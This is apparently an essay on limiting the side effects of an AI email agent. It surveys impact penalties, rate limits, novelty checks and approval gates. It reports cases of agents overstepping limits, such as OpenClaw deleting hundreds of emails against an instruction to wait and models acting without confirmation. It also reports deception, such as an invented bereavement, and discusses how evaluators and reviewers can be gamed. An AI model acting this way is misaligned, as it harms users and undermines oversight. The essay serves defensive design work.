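The two weights, called caring coefficients, set how selfish or selfless the agent is. The value to others can be either an average over what they might want or the worst case. In a third version, the agent loses points for leaving others worse off than at the start but gains none for leaving them better off.

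The researchers tested the average version in a simulated kitchen that the agent shared with the next user. They compared it with an agent that considered future users but assumed they were copies of itself. When peanuts had contaminated the kitchen and the next user had an allergy, the comparison agent cleaned up in one step, which was enough for itself but left the next user unable to cook. The agent using the average version took two steps to disinfect the kitchen. In another test, the comparison agent was tall and put the salt on the top shelf, so the next user, who was shorter, needed an extra step to get it.

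An email agent could easily make the tall agent's mistake. It can read 60 messages in seconds, so if it judged the burden on other people by how much the messages would bother the agent itself, it would see no reason not to send them.

The agent can also give each person a different weight. In one game, the shortest path to the exit crosses someone's garden, and the owner loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through. If the agent gives the owner a weight of 0, it walks through the garden. With a weight of 1 it goes around, and with a weight of 10 it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third person to take the longer path too. In another game, a small weight on the next user helped that user while barely reducing the agent's own reward, but with a high enough weight the agent did so much for the next user that their average reward fell.

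Weights like these would make the agent account for the strangers in Dana's case. If each of them spends three minutes reading and declining an invitation, the twenty invitations use an hour of other people's time to get one expected speaker. The agent would have to weigh that hour even if none of them ever thought of Dana again. But the designer would again have to set a value by hand, this time by deciding how many minutes of a stranger's time a speaker is worth. Alamdari and colleagues call comparing rewards between agents a classic philosophical problem and admit that the right weights may be hard to determine. Minutes may still be easier to value than units of goodwill.

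In these experiments, the other people act only after the agent has finished. The 2021 preprint includes a formula for people who act at the same time as the agent, which is closer to how correspondence works, but the agent has to estimate each person's reward at every step. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) also defines harm by an action's effect on what other agents can do, for systems that plan with explicit rules.

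Goodwill depends on what people believe about Dana, and beliefs are harder to track than physical supplies such as salt. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extended the kitchen experiments to effects on knowledge and belief. In one test, the robot could save time by putting all the dishes and utensils in the same cupboard, but the next person expected to find each item where it had been. In another, the robot could knock over a wet-floor sign, and the person would then assume the floor was dry and slip. The paper's agent did not leave the person worse off in any of the five tests. An agent that ignored other people left the person worse off in four, and one that assumed the person could see everything did so in three. The researchers wrote the person's possible behaviour by hand, so the robot had a good idea of how the person might act.

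This method counts a false belief only if it leaves the person worse off. If ChatGPT did invent a bereavement to get the ticket fee cancelled, the customer service agent might lose nothing by believing it, so a lie that nobody discovers would get no penalty. Klassen and colleagues point out this limitation and suggest that a designer might want to penalise false beliefs directly.

### A penalty weight that learns from offences

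All these methods leave open how large the penalty weight should be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it as the agent works. They also replace the learned Q values with scores from several evaluators, which can be language models. The penalty for an action is

sum over the evaluators of |score of the action − score of the baseline action|

The agent then chooses the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times this penalty. After each action, λ changes according to the rule

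new λ = old λ + η × (observed loss − target rate)

where η (eta) is the step size. Suppose that the loss is 1 for an offence and 0 otherwise, the target rate is 5 per cent and the step size is 0.1. An offence raises λ by 0.095 and an inoffensive message lowers it by 0.005, so 19 inoffensive messages cancel one offence. The weight therefore stays level when one message in 20 offends. This λ does the same job as a shadow price, but the agent arrives at it from experience.

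The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that labels choices involving deception, betrayal, theft and other violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The trust score covered loyalty, promises and relationships, so it is the closest of the five to goodwill. Separate calls to Sonnet counted the violations. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each of two games.

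| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Always the safest option | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |

The violation rates stayed fairly close to the targets, though they slightly exceeded the strictest one in both games. With a 15 per cent target, the agent lost no reward in *Hero of Kendrickstone* and about a fifth of its reward in *Pendragon Rising*. The table includes only avoidable violations, meaning those beyond what the least harmful available option would cause. That option was also the baseline, since these games have no option to do nothing. Dana's agent could likewise use the least offensive available reply as its baseline, which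 would avoid treating silence as harmless.

Overman and Bayati also prove a limit on the share of offences. If λ starts at zero, then

share of offences ≤ target rate + (L/η + 1) / number of actions

where L is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline action. The proof assumes that the baseline action never offends. The last term shrinks as the agent takes more actions, but Dana has only 60 invitations to send. If L is 0.8, about as high as the weight rose in the games with a 5 per cent target, and the step size is 0.1, the limit is 20 per cent, or 12 offended people. A larger step size gives a tighter limit, but then a single complaint can be enough to force the agent back to its baseline action.

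The rule also needs feedback to arrive early enough for the agent to use it. Late feedback loosens the limit, and an agent that sends all 60 invitations within a minute gets no feedback until it has sent them all.

The greatest difficulty is that most people don't say when a message has annoyed them. In the games, a model checked every choice for violations, but Dana would learn of an offence only if someone complained or became noticeably colder. If Dana notices one offence in five, a rule that limits noticed offences to 5 per cent of messages allows a true rate of 25 per cent. Out of 60 invitations, 15 would offend and Dana would notice three of them.

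Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the observed losses matter less over time if they average to zero. Unnoticed offences don't average out, because every one of them makes the agent look better than it is. Dana could lower the target to 1 per cent, which would bring the true rate back to 5 per cent, but only if one in five offences really is noticed. People also differ in how readily they complain. If close colleagues speak up while strangers just delete the email, an agent that writes mostly to strangers will seem almost faultless, and its penalty weight will fall.

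### Whether a language model can fill the gap

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, objects more broadly that impact measures require the agent to observe the state of the world, which limits the measures to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds. Osogami adds that researchers have done little work on impact measures for agents that see only part of their surroundings. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) had already listed this as an open question. The problem is especially serious for goodwill, because Dana's agent can't check what Ruth thinks the way a robot can usually check whether a vase is broken.

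A language model could estimate how an agent's messages affect a relationship. Overman and Bayati's method accepts any numerical score, so an evaluator model could read Dana's correspondence with Ruth and score how likely Ruth would be to give a reference after receiving each draft. Nobody would have to list the possible states of the relationship. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about people, so they would usually rate a third reminder in two days as irritating. A capable agent might learn to write whatever its evaluators score well, but it would still have more information than an agent with no estimate.

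These estimates have to be quite accurate, however. Overman and Bayati calculate that errors in the scores can reduce the penalty by up to twice the total error. The pushy request changes Ruth's three figures by 0.3 in total. If each estimate is off by 0.05, the total error is 0.15, and twice that could hide the whole change. A model is unlikely to estimate the chance of a reference to within 0.05 from an inbox.

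The errors may partly cancel when the evaluator compares drafts. If it overestimates how much Ruth likes Dana, it will probably do so for every draft, so it may still rank them correctly. Language models are therefore likely to be better at choosing the more considerate of two messages to Ruth than at deciding whether Ruth or a stranger should get the request. They will also miss anything that isn't in the inbox.

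Even if language models understand this much about people, telling the agent to be considerate may not be enough to replace the penalty. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with models that drove tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, usually using 2 units. When the instructions included behaving morally, five of the six models tested with reasoning switched on killed fewer than 6 per cent of the animals. Without that instruction, all six killed more than 84 per cent. Even with it, adding four lines about how the tractor works raised the rate from 3 to 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 4 to 39 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

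All the models could use the controls, and they almost never hit rocks, which used up 10 units of fuel and damaged the tractor. Annoying a recipient is more like harming an animal than hitting a rock, because the agent loses nothing unless someone includes the harm in its score. A rough penalty for lost goodwill has faults, but it may be more reliable than an instruction to be considerate.

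## The case for fixed limits: reversibility, new recipients and message rates

Dana could also leave the agent's objective unchanged and put the limits in the software between the agent and the mailbox. The agent would still try to fill the five slots in the way it rated best, but the software would block any message that broke one of Dana's rules, such as a thirteenth invitation in a week or an email to a stranger.

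These rules don't require an estimate of how much goodwill a favour uses. A limit of 12 messages a week stays the same whether a colleague's favour uses 2 units of goodwill or 3. Choosing 12 is still a judgement about how patient other people are, but Dana makes it only once, and anyone can read and test the number.

Fixed rules also hold when the agent's judgement fails. A few extra lines in the prompt weakened HarvestBench's instruction to behave morally, but extra text can't alter a counter the model can't access. Nylas, whose software connects programs to mailboxes, gives this reason for storing its recommended counter separately from the model. Its guide to sending email without human review also recommends a list of permitted recipients, a key that blocks duplicates, a log of every decision and an off switch.

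These limits work only if every message passes through the same software. If the agent can also open a browser and sign in to Dana's webmail, the counter will miss any messages the agent sends from there.

### Four classes of action

A reversibility class describes how fully someone can undo an action and what undoing it would require. Four classes cover most of what Dana's agent does.

| Class | Example | What the software does |
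|---|---|---|
| Private and undoable | Drafting an invitation | Lets the agent go ahead |
| Undoable for a short time | Sending an invitation that the outbox holds for ten minutes | Cancels it if Dana or another check objects in time |
| Repairable at a social cost | Inviting Ruth twice | Counts it against a limit |
| Not repairable | Telling Ruth's manager that Ruth plans to retire | Waits for Dana's approval |

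Hardly anyone minds getting an invitation ten minutes later, but delayed sending helps only if somebody checks the outbox during those ten minutes. If Dana is asleep, all 60 invitations still go out.

The same send command can belong to different classes, so the software has to check the content and the recipient as well as the command. Suppose the agent emails the news that Ruth plans to retire. If the email goes to Dana's own address, it is a private note. If it goes to a discreet friend of Ruth's, Dana can apologise and ask the friend to keep quiet. If it goes to Ruth's manager, nobody can undo the disclosure. An email to the same manager about a room booking would be harmless.

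*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels each tool by its effect. In EffectWorld, the paper's simulated office, a "pure" tool only computes something, a "read" tool looks at data, a "write" tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a "destructive" tool does something nobody can undo. The agent has to get the user's confirmation before it takes a destructive action. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though it only adds a message to the sender's mailbox.

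Qwen3-4B, a small open model, deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times in 498 tasks. After training on EffectWorld examples, it stopped doing so on the kinds of task it had practised. But in an online shop with unfamiliar tools, two trained versions paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 24 and 37 times in 547 tasks, compared with 7 for the original model. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the models had learned to associate asking for confirmation with particular tool names. Software that blocked these actions until they were confirmed would have prevented the mistakes, provided somebody had labelled the shop's tools correctly.

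Labels on tools can also be too coarse. Some tasks referred to a contact by a first name that two people shared, and the agent had to ask which one the user meant before changing anything. A correct guess still counted as a failure. Every version tested scored zero on these tasks, and one trained version invited the wrong person to a meeting in 22 of 45 cases. EffectWorld labels creating a calendar event as a write, so the agent could invite the wrong person without breaking the confirmation rule, even though an invitation can reach people just as an email does.

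Larger models would probably ask more often, but they make other mistakes that fixed rules can catch. Kovalenko and Redchych cite Li (2026), who found that frontier agents repeated an action in 56 to 74 per cent of episodes where its result was still pending or the same request arrived twice. Keys that let the receiving system recognise a repeat reduced the rate from 28 to 4 per cent. With such a key, Ruth would get one invitation however many times the agent tried to send it.

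### How often agents do something irreversible

If irreversible actions are rare, Dana has time to check each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimates that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The company drew 998,481 tool calls at random from the service through which other companies' programs use its models, and had Claude classify each one. In that sample, 0.8 per cent is about 8,000 calls.

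This figure is a share of tool calls, and an agent may make hundreds of calls for one task. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where agents edit the same files repeatedly. Anthropic notes that its sample overrepresents such work. It also couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones, and its staff couldn't check Claude's labels against the underlying data because privacy rules prevented them from reading it.

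Irreversible actions would make up a much higher share of the work of an agent that handles mail. If Dana's agent reads 100 messages, drafts 60 invitations and sends them all, 60 of its 220 actions are irreversible, or about 27 per cent. If each of those needed approval, Dana would have to approve every invitation, which is the whole job.

Counting calls one at a time also hides repetition. In Anthropic's study, automatic meeting reminders scored 1.7 for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests into one session, so a fourth reminder could look as harmless as the first.

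### What software can learn or undo

An agent might learn which actions are hard to reverse. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define an action's degree of reversibility as the agent's chance of getting back to the earlier state if it then behaves in the way most likely to get it there. The degree is 1 if the agent can certainly undo the action and 0 if it can't.

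Reversibility is hard to calculate exactly, but it can be estimated from the order of events. The method takes two observations from the agent's history, shuffles them, and trains a model to predict which came first. If one always comes before the other, as an intact vase does before a broken one, the change is probably irreversible. The designer sets a threshold for the model's confidence. One version of the agent loses points when an action crosses the threshold. The other blocks any action that crosses it and picks again until it finds one that is reversible enough.

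They prove that, for a given way of behaving,

estimated reversibility ≥ true reversibility / 2

If an estimate of 0.05 is accurate, the true chance of getting back is therefore at most 0.1. An action may pass with a high estimate and still be irreversible.

The method can learn from recorded data, so in principle it could learn from Dana's old mail. But Grinsztajn and colleagues warn that the model may confuse habit with irreversibility. If Dana always thanks speakers after an event, the model could treat thanking them as irreversible. The researchers reduce this risk by assuming that the agent's behaviour keeps changing and isn't too predictable, which may not be true of anyone's correspondence.

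*When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a learned classifier of this kind to decide when an agent should ask a person to step in. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the 2021 method for looking only a fixed number of steps ahead and for using a single threshold, which it considers too blunt for varied situations. Both problems would matter for goodwill, since one colleague might forgive Dana within hours and another only after months.

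Undo systems try to reverse the action itself. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often find it easier to judge a result than to check a plan, so the agent should act first and let the user undo what went wrong. For each action, GoEX looks in a table for a way to reverse it. If it finds none, it has a language model write one and records whether it worked. A developer who wants a guarantee that actions can be reversed can fill in the table beforehand and restrict the agent to the actions listed there.

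This works well for files and databases. GoEX can even undo the deletion of an email by keeping a copy. Patil and colleagues also give the example of undoing a Slack message by deleting it, but that doesn't help if the recipient has already read it. They acknowledge that sending an email isn't really reversible.

For such cases GoEX limits the damage by limiting the agent's access. The agent might be allowed to read mail but not send it, or get the login for only the service that the user's request mentions. This is weak protection against the error in the paper's running example, where an assistant that is meant to email the user's boss sends something sensitive to the wrong person. The login it needs to email the boss also lets it email other people.

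### Whether this person has heard from Dana before

A novelty check looks at the recipients. Before an email leaves, the software asks four questions:

1. Has Dana written to each of these people before?
2. Has Dana written to them about this subject?
3. Has Dana written to them in this role, such as event organiser or member of the school committee?
4. Has Dana ever included all of them in one thread?

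If any answer is no, the software holds the message. Only messages that Dana wrote or approved count as history. Otherwise, once the agent had sent a stranger one unwanted email, the software would treat that stranger as a known contact. If someone else wrote first, a reply on the same subject can go through.

The fourth question comes from research on email viruses. In *Detecting Viral Propagations Using Email Behavior Profiles*, Stolfo, Li and colleagues flagged an email if no earlier email had included all of its recipients. Suppose Dana has sent one email to Ruth, Leo and Sam, and another to Ruth, Leo and Priya. An email to Sam and Priya would raise an alarm even though Dana knows both.

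The researchers added simulated virus messages to real mail from 15 volunteers. The check, combined with measures of how much each person sent and to whom, caught up to 99 per cent of the viral emails, with a false-alarm rate of 0.9 per cent for outgoing mail. When the virus sent only one email every five days, the system caught 60 per cent. An agent's mistakes may look more like the slow virus's emails. The agent has also read Dana's mail, so it can choose more plausible recipients than a virus that picks addresses at random.

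The fourth question stops being useful if Dana ever writes to all 60 people in a single message, because every later combination of them is a subset of that list and passes. None of the 15 volunteers had ever written to their whole address book at once, but party invitations and change-of-address notes come close.

The table uses invented figures to show what Dana would have to do under the four questions in an ordinary week, if the agent sends 80 messages. It counts each message under the first question that message fails.

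| First question failed | Messages |
|---|---|
| New person | 6 |
| New subject | 9 |
| New role | 2 |
| New combination | 3 |
| None | 60 |

Dana gets 20 alarms a week, about three a day. If the agent makes one serious mistake a month and the check catches it, 79 of the 80 alarms Dana sees in four weeks are false. Reading all 80 takes 40 minutes, at half a minute each. That seems worthwhile to prevent one serious mistake, as long as Dana is still reading carefully when the real alarm arrives.

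At the virus detector's rate of 0.9 per cent, Dana would get fewer than one false alarm a week, but that system looked mainly for bursts of mail. Dropping the question about subjects would remove up to nine of the 20 alarms, but that question is the most likely to stop the agent from telling a work contact about someone's pregnancy. The subject and role questions usually need a model to interpret the message, so they are harder to inspect than a search of old addresses.

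The alarms won't become less frequent as the software learns Dana's habits. When Stolfo and colleagues compared successive periods in eight people's mail, how often those people wrote to each recipient had changed significantly in about 60 per cent of the comparisons.

A gentler rule allows some new contacts without asking. iTnews' *IM security* describes a limit for instant messaging that keeps a list of the last few people a user has talked to (five, for example) and allows messages to two people outside that list each day. Williamson designed a similar limit for email, based on the observation that viruses send mail much faster than people do, and to different addresses. At two new people a day, Dana's agent would need ten days to write to the 20 strangers.

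### A bucket of five messages

A token bucket limits the average rate of messages while still allowing a short burst. Each message uses one token. The software adds tokens at a steady rate, up to the bucket's capacity, and when the bucket is empty the next message has to wait. The most an agent can send in a period is

capacity + tokens added per day × number of days

With a capacity of five and one new token a day, the agent can send at most 5 + 7 = 12 messages in any seven days. It reaches 12 only if the bucket is full at the start, and over several months it averages at most about one a day. The wording of the rule matters because if the software refilled the bucket to five every day, the agent could send 40 messages in seven days.

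The slower pace would help Dana. Suppose everyone answers within a day, and the agent first asks five people, then one more each day until five have accepted. It never has more invitations out than places left, so nobody accepts only to be told that the place is gone. When the agent wrote to all 60 people, about seven were told that.

But the limit also changes whom the agent asks. Every message uses one token, so the agent does best by starting with the ten close colleagues, who are the most likely to say yes. If it then asks two acquaintances, it has about a 70 per cent chance of filling all five slots within the week. On the earlier estimates, those 12 messages would use 32 units of goodwill, more than the 25 Dana was willing to allow for the event. A plain message limit therefore protects strangers best and close colleagues worst. Dana could correct this with a smaller bucket for close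 colleagues, but she would have to decide who belongs in it.

Vendors suggest much looser limits. Nylas recommends starting with 50 messages an hour and 200 a day for each mailbox, so all 60 of Dana's invitations could go out in little more than an hour. These figures are meant to stop a runaway program before the mail provider does. According to Nylas, Gmail cuts off personal accounts at about 500 messages a day and business accounts at about 2,000.

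How the software counts messages can also weaken a limit. Nylas's guide advises resetting the count on a fixed clock, which would let an agent send 50 messages just before the hour and 50 just after it. Its sample code avoids this problem by counting messages from the last 60 minutes instead.

### Many agents and one inbox

A limit works only on what it counts, and each way of counting leaves a gap.

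| The limit applies to | It stops | It still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Each task | One task that writes to all 60 people | Twelve tasks that write to five people each |
| Each agent | One agent starting task after task | Dana's other agent writing to the same people |
| Each principal | All of Dana's agents together sending too much | Every message going to Ruth |
| Each principal and recipient | Dana's agents pestering Ruth | Forty other people's agents writing to Ruth |
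| Each recipient | Too much mail reaching Ruth from anyone | Trivial requests using up the limit before an urgent one |

tianpan.co's *Your Agent's Outbox Is Your Next Deliverability Incident* recommends limits for each run of an agent, for each agent over time, and for each recipient's mail domain, such as gmail.com. The limit for each agent catches a coordinating program that starts many runs, every one of which looks reasonable alone. The domain limit keeps mail providers from treating the sender as a spammer. It does little for Ruth, because everyone with an address at the same provider shares the allowance.

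Suppose Ruth has 40 colleagues, and each has an agent that may write to her once a week. All 40 agents can stay within their limits while Ruth gets eight requests every working day. At five minutes each, these take three hours and twenty minutes a week. Only Ruth or her mail provider can see the total, so none of the senders has any reason to hold back.

A cap on the messages Ruth receives would stop the flood, but it would let messages in by order of arrival, and Ruth would prefer the important ones. Ruth doesn't know which those are before reading them, but the senders often have a fair idea.

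### Letting the recipient set the price

In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) argue that senders flood people with messages because they can't tell who would welcome one and don't pay for the time they waste when they guess wrong. The paper proposes an attention bond to make senders use what they know.

The recipient first announces a price. A stranger who wants to write has to deposit at least that much, or the system destroys the message. The recipient reads the message and then decides whether to keep the deposit or return it. The bond applies only to first contact, so friends can go on writing for free. If φ (phi) is the price and p is the chance that the recipient keeps it, the sender should write only when

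value of the message to the sender > cost of sending + p × φ

Suppose a speaker is worth $40 to Dana and sending an email costs nothing. If 5 per cent of strangers accept, each invitation is worth $2 on average. If the strangers ask for a $5 bond and half of them keep it, each invitation costs $2.50 on average, so Dana's agent doesn't invite them. If the agent instead picks strangers whose work suits the event, perhaps 15 per cent accept and only one in five keeps the bond. Each invitation is then worth an average of $6 and costs $1, so the agent sends it.

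Contacting strangers used almost none of Dana's goodwill budget. A bond instead charges for a stranger's time at a price the stranger sets, so nobody else has to guess it. A perfect spam filter would also spare recipients unwanted mail, but it wouldn't show senders what people want. A flat tax on email would charge as much for writing to a friend as to a stranger.

Recipients could abuse the bond by setting the price too high. Loder and colleagues work out the best price for a simple case in which the values of messages spread evenly over a range and the recipient always keeps the deposit. For the recipient alone, the best price is

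(greatest net value to a sender + average net harm to the recipient) / 2

The best price for everyone as a whole is the average harm a message does. If the most valuable message is worth $10 to its sender and the average one does $1 of harm, that price is $1, but a greedy recipient charges $5.50. A price of $5.50 deters 55 per cent of the messages people would otherwise send, compared with 10 per cent at $1.

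A writer at *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* predicted that the system would cost billions of dollars to build and that people would hate it because it would be a constant source of fraud. Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, argued that hijacked computers might make the scheme unworkable. Agents could worsen this problem, since an attacker who took over Dana's agent might be able to post bonds with Dana's money.

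The amounts would also have to be larger than people once imagined. BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks* describes Van Alstyne's plan to make spammers pay a few cents for every unwanted message. A few cents per message might ruin someone who sends millions of emails, but it wouldn't stop Dana's agent from sending 20 invitations worth $2 each.

### One bad email to Ruth

The most serious objection to fixed limits is that a single message can comply with all of them and still end a friendship. Suppose Ruth is helping with the event, and the agent forwards her the planning thread so she can see the schedule. In that thread, Dana told another organiser that Ruth's talk last year was dull.

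The email is the only one the agent sends that day, so a rate-limit token is available. The novelty check raises no alarm because Ruth is the only recipient and Dana writes to her every week, often about the event and always as an organiser. The better Dana knows someone, the fewer alarms the check will raise, although Dana has more to lose with Ruth than with any of the strangers the check protects.

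A more specific rule would catch this email. The software could hold any forwarded text that the new recipient hasn't already received, without interpreting the text. But each rule of this kind covers only a mistake that somebody has already thought of. The agent might summarise the thread instead of forwarding it, and this rule wouldn't catch that or an invented bereavement.

Rate limits are still worth having because they are easy to add and limit how many people an agent can offend before someone notices. They prevent most of the harm when an agent would otherwise mildly annoy 20 strangers. But one email is enough to offend Ruth, so the software would have to treat everything the agent sends to close colleagues as irreparable and wait for Dana's approval. That would have prevented the damage here if Dana had scrolled down far enough to see the remark about the talk.

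## The case for approving drafts, and how well people do it

Dana could let the agent write every message but send none without her approval, a rule called an approval gate. The main argument for it is that Dana knows things about people that aren't recorded anywhere. She remembers that the audience's questions last year upset Ruth, and that Sam and Priya have avoided each other since they competed for the same job.

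Hospitals have similar gaps in their records. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, had a language model look for errors in AI-drafted replies to patients at Stanford. The model was poor at spotting breaches of clinic procedure, partly because staff sometimes hadn't written the procedures down. Old messages contain some of what staff know. When the model was given up to five similar past exchanges, its error labels exactly matched a physician's in 50 of 100 sampled messages, up from 33 but still only half.

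A gate can also stop mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule against. If the agent invented a bereavement, for example, Dana would know at once that nobody had died. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), 63.7 per cent of the 300 people surveyed said they would rather review an agent's message than let it go out automatically.

### What Dana needs to see

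An approval gate for email has four steps:

1. The agent puts a draft in a queue. It can read mail and write drafts, but it has no permission to send.
2. The software works out what sending the draft would do and shows this next to the text.
3. Dana approves the draft, edits it or rejects it.
4. The software sends the version Dana approved, once, to the recipients she saw. If the agent changes anything after that, it needs a new approval.

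In the opinion piece *EqualAI CEO*, Vogel (2026) argues for the separation in step 1, saying that permission to read an inbox should not automatically become permission to send from it. Vogel's example is the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton, whose assistant, Instinct, sent an email without consulting her. Stanton called the email innocuous, but she hadn't agreed to it.

The text of a draft is only part of what Dana is approving. When the agent forwarded the planning thread to Ruth, the new text could have been a friendly line about the schedule, but the damage was in the earlier messages included below it.

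| Shown next to the draft | Example | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every recipient, including the members of mailing lists | "Organisers" has 14 members, and Ruth is one | A remark about Ruth that reaches Ruth |
| Older messages that someone will see for the first time | Ruth will receive 11 messages she hasn't read | The comment that her talk was dull |
| Promises made in Dana's name | "Dana will chair the afternoon session" | A promise Dana can't keep |
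| Facts stated, with a source for each | "Death in the family": no source found | An invented bereavement |

Ordinary software can fill in the first two rows from the mail system. A language model has to read the draft to fill in the other two, and the model may miss a promise or a false statement.

The evidence on whether better displays help is mixed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An assistant for people reviewing court cases, tested in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by more than a quarter. Reviewers made 48 per cent fewer errors about the debtor's address. The assistant may have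 helped because the reviewers had a list of specific requirements to judge one at a time. Dana might likewise judge better if asked "Should Ruth see these 11 messages?" than if asked only to approve the email.

### An instruction that the agent lost

Telling the agent to ask first might not give Dana the same protection. Summer Yue, Director of Alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent that can work in a person's email. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* recounts that Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted hundreds of emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

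Yue blamed the size of the inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long job fills the context, many agents replace the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue said the summary left out the instruction to wait. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which was never large enough to trigger compaction.

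*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) recreated the failure. An agent with the same instruction obeyed it before compaction. The compacted summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, and when the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. Compaction seems especially likely to drop instructions of this kind. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real sessions with coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

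"Lost in Context Compaction" proposes saving such instructions separately from the summary. This would help, but the model would still have to follow them. After the deletions, OpenClaw told Yue that it had stored a rule in its memory to get explicit approval before acting. A gate in the mail software doesn't depend on the model's memory. If the software had blocked each deletion until Yue confirmed it, no emails would have been lost even if the summary left out her instruction.

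### When two minutes of review are worth it

Even if an agent can't send a draft without approval, the approval step is useful only if the reviewer catches enough mistakes to justify the time. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), the usual starting point, describes LookOut, a Microsoft assistant for email. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the chance that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked them, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, depending on which option had the highest expected value.

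Asking wastes the person's time when they would have said yes anyway, but it prevents actions they don't want. Horvitz showed that this tradeoff gives two thresholds for the probability that the person wants the action. The assistant should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one.

The same reasoning works for a draft. Let q be the chance that the draft is bad, b the value of a good message, L the loss from a bad one and k the cost of a review, all in minutes of Dana's time. If Dana never misses a mistake, the expected values are

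send without asking: (1 − q) × b − q × L

ask first: (1 − q) × b − k

drop the message: 0

An agent should send a message without asking when q × L is less than k, where q is the chance that the draft is bad, L is the time it takes to put a bad message right, and k is the time a review takes. If a bad message takes 500 minutes to put right, a good one is worth 20 minutes and a review takes two, the agent should send without asking only when the chance of a bad draft is below 0.4 per cent. It should drop the message when that chance is above 90 per cent, and ask in between.

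But people do miss mistakes. If Dana catches a share s of the bad drafts, review is worth its cost when

s × q × L > k

Suppose 2 per cent of drafts are bad. If Dana catches 80 per cent of them, each review takes 2 minutes and saves 8 on average. If she catches 13.6 per cent, a review saves 1.36 minutes on average, so she would do better to let the drafts go out unread. She breaks even if she catches 20 per cent.

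The share she catches depends partly on how long she looks. In the model in Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, the chance of finding a mistake within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a mistake that is there. If κ is two minutes for Dana, two minutes of reading catch 63 per cent of bad drafts. With the same loss and the same 2 per cent of bad drafts, and ignoring the time it takes to fix a draft, her best choice is to read for about 3.2 minutes and catch 80 per cent. One draft in 250 then goes out with a mistake in it.

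If the agent improves and only 1 per cent of its drafts are bad, Dana's best reading time falls to about 1.8 minutes. She catches 60 per cent of the bad drafts, so one draft in 250 still goes out with a mistake. Lijo shows that in general, until the agent in the model is good enough for the reviewer to stop checking, improving it saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the number of mistakes that get through.

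This assumes Dana knows how often the agent is wrong. If she thinks its error rate is a tenth of what it really is, she will stop checking and lose about 4.8 minutes per draft once she has dealt with the consequences. If she thinks the rate is ten times too high, she will lose about 2.8 minutes per draft to extra checking, so it is better to trust the agent too little than too much. Lijo tested misplaced trust only on an AI reviewer, which was given nine figures to check in each brief. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer figures than when they gave the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs rather than none.

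A few weeks without trouble isn't enough evidence for Dana to stop reviewing the agent's drafts. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.4 per cent of them are bad, she would have to check about 750 carefully and find nothing wrong. At 80 messages a week, that would take more than nine weeks.

### One dangerous command

The 13.6 per cent figure comes from the largest of these tests of how well people approve an agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) explains why the company was replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the article promotes the change.

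Users approved 97 per cent of the permission prompts. This alone doesn't show that they were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. If 2 per cent of Dana's drafts were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 98 per cent. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented. It is easier to have an opinion about a plan than about a shell command, and a user may reject a plan because they want something different, rather than because they found a danger in it. Still, the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

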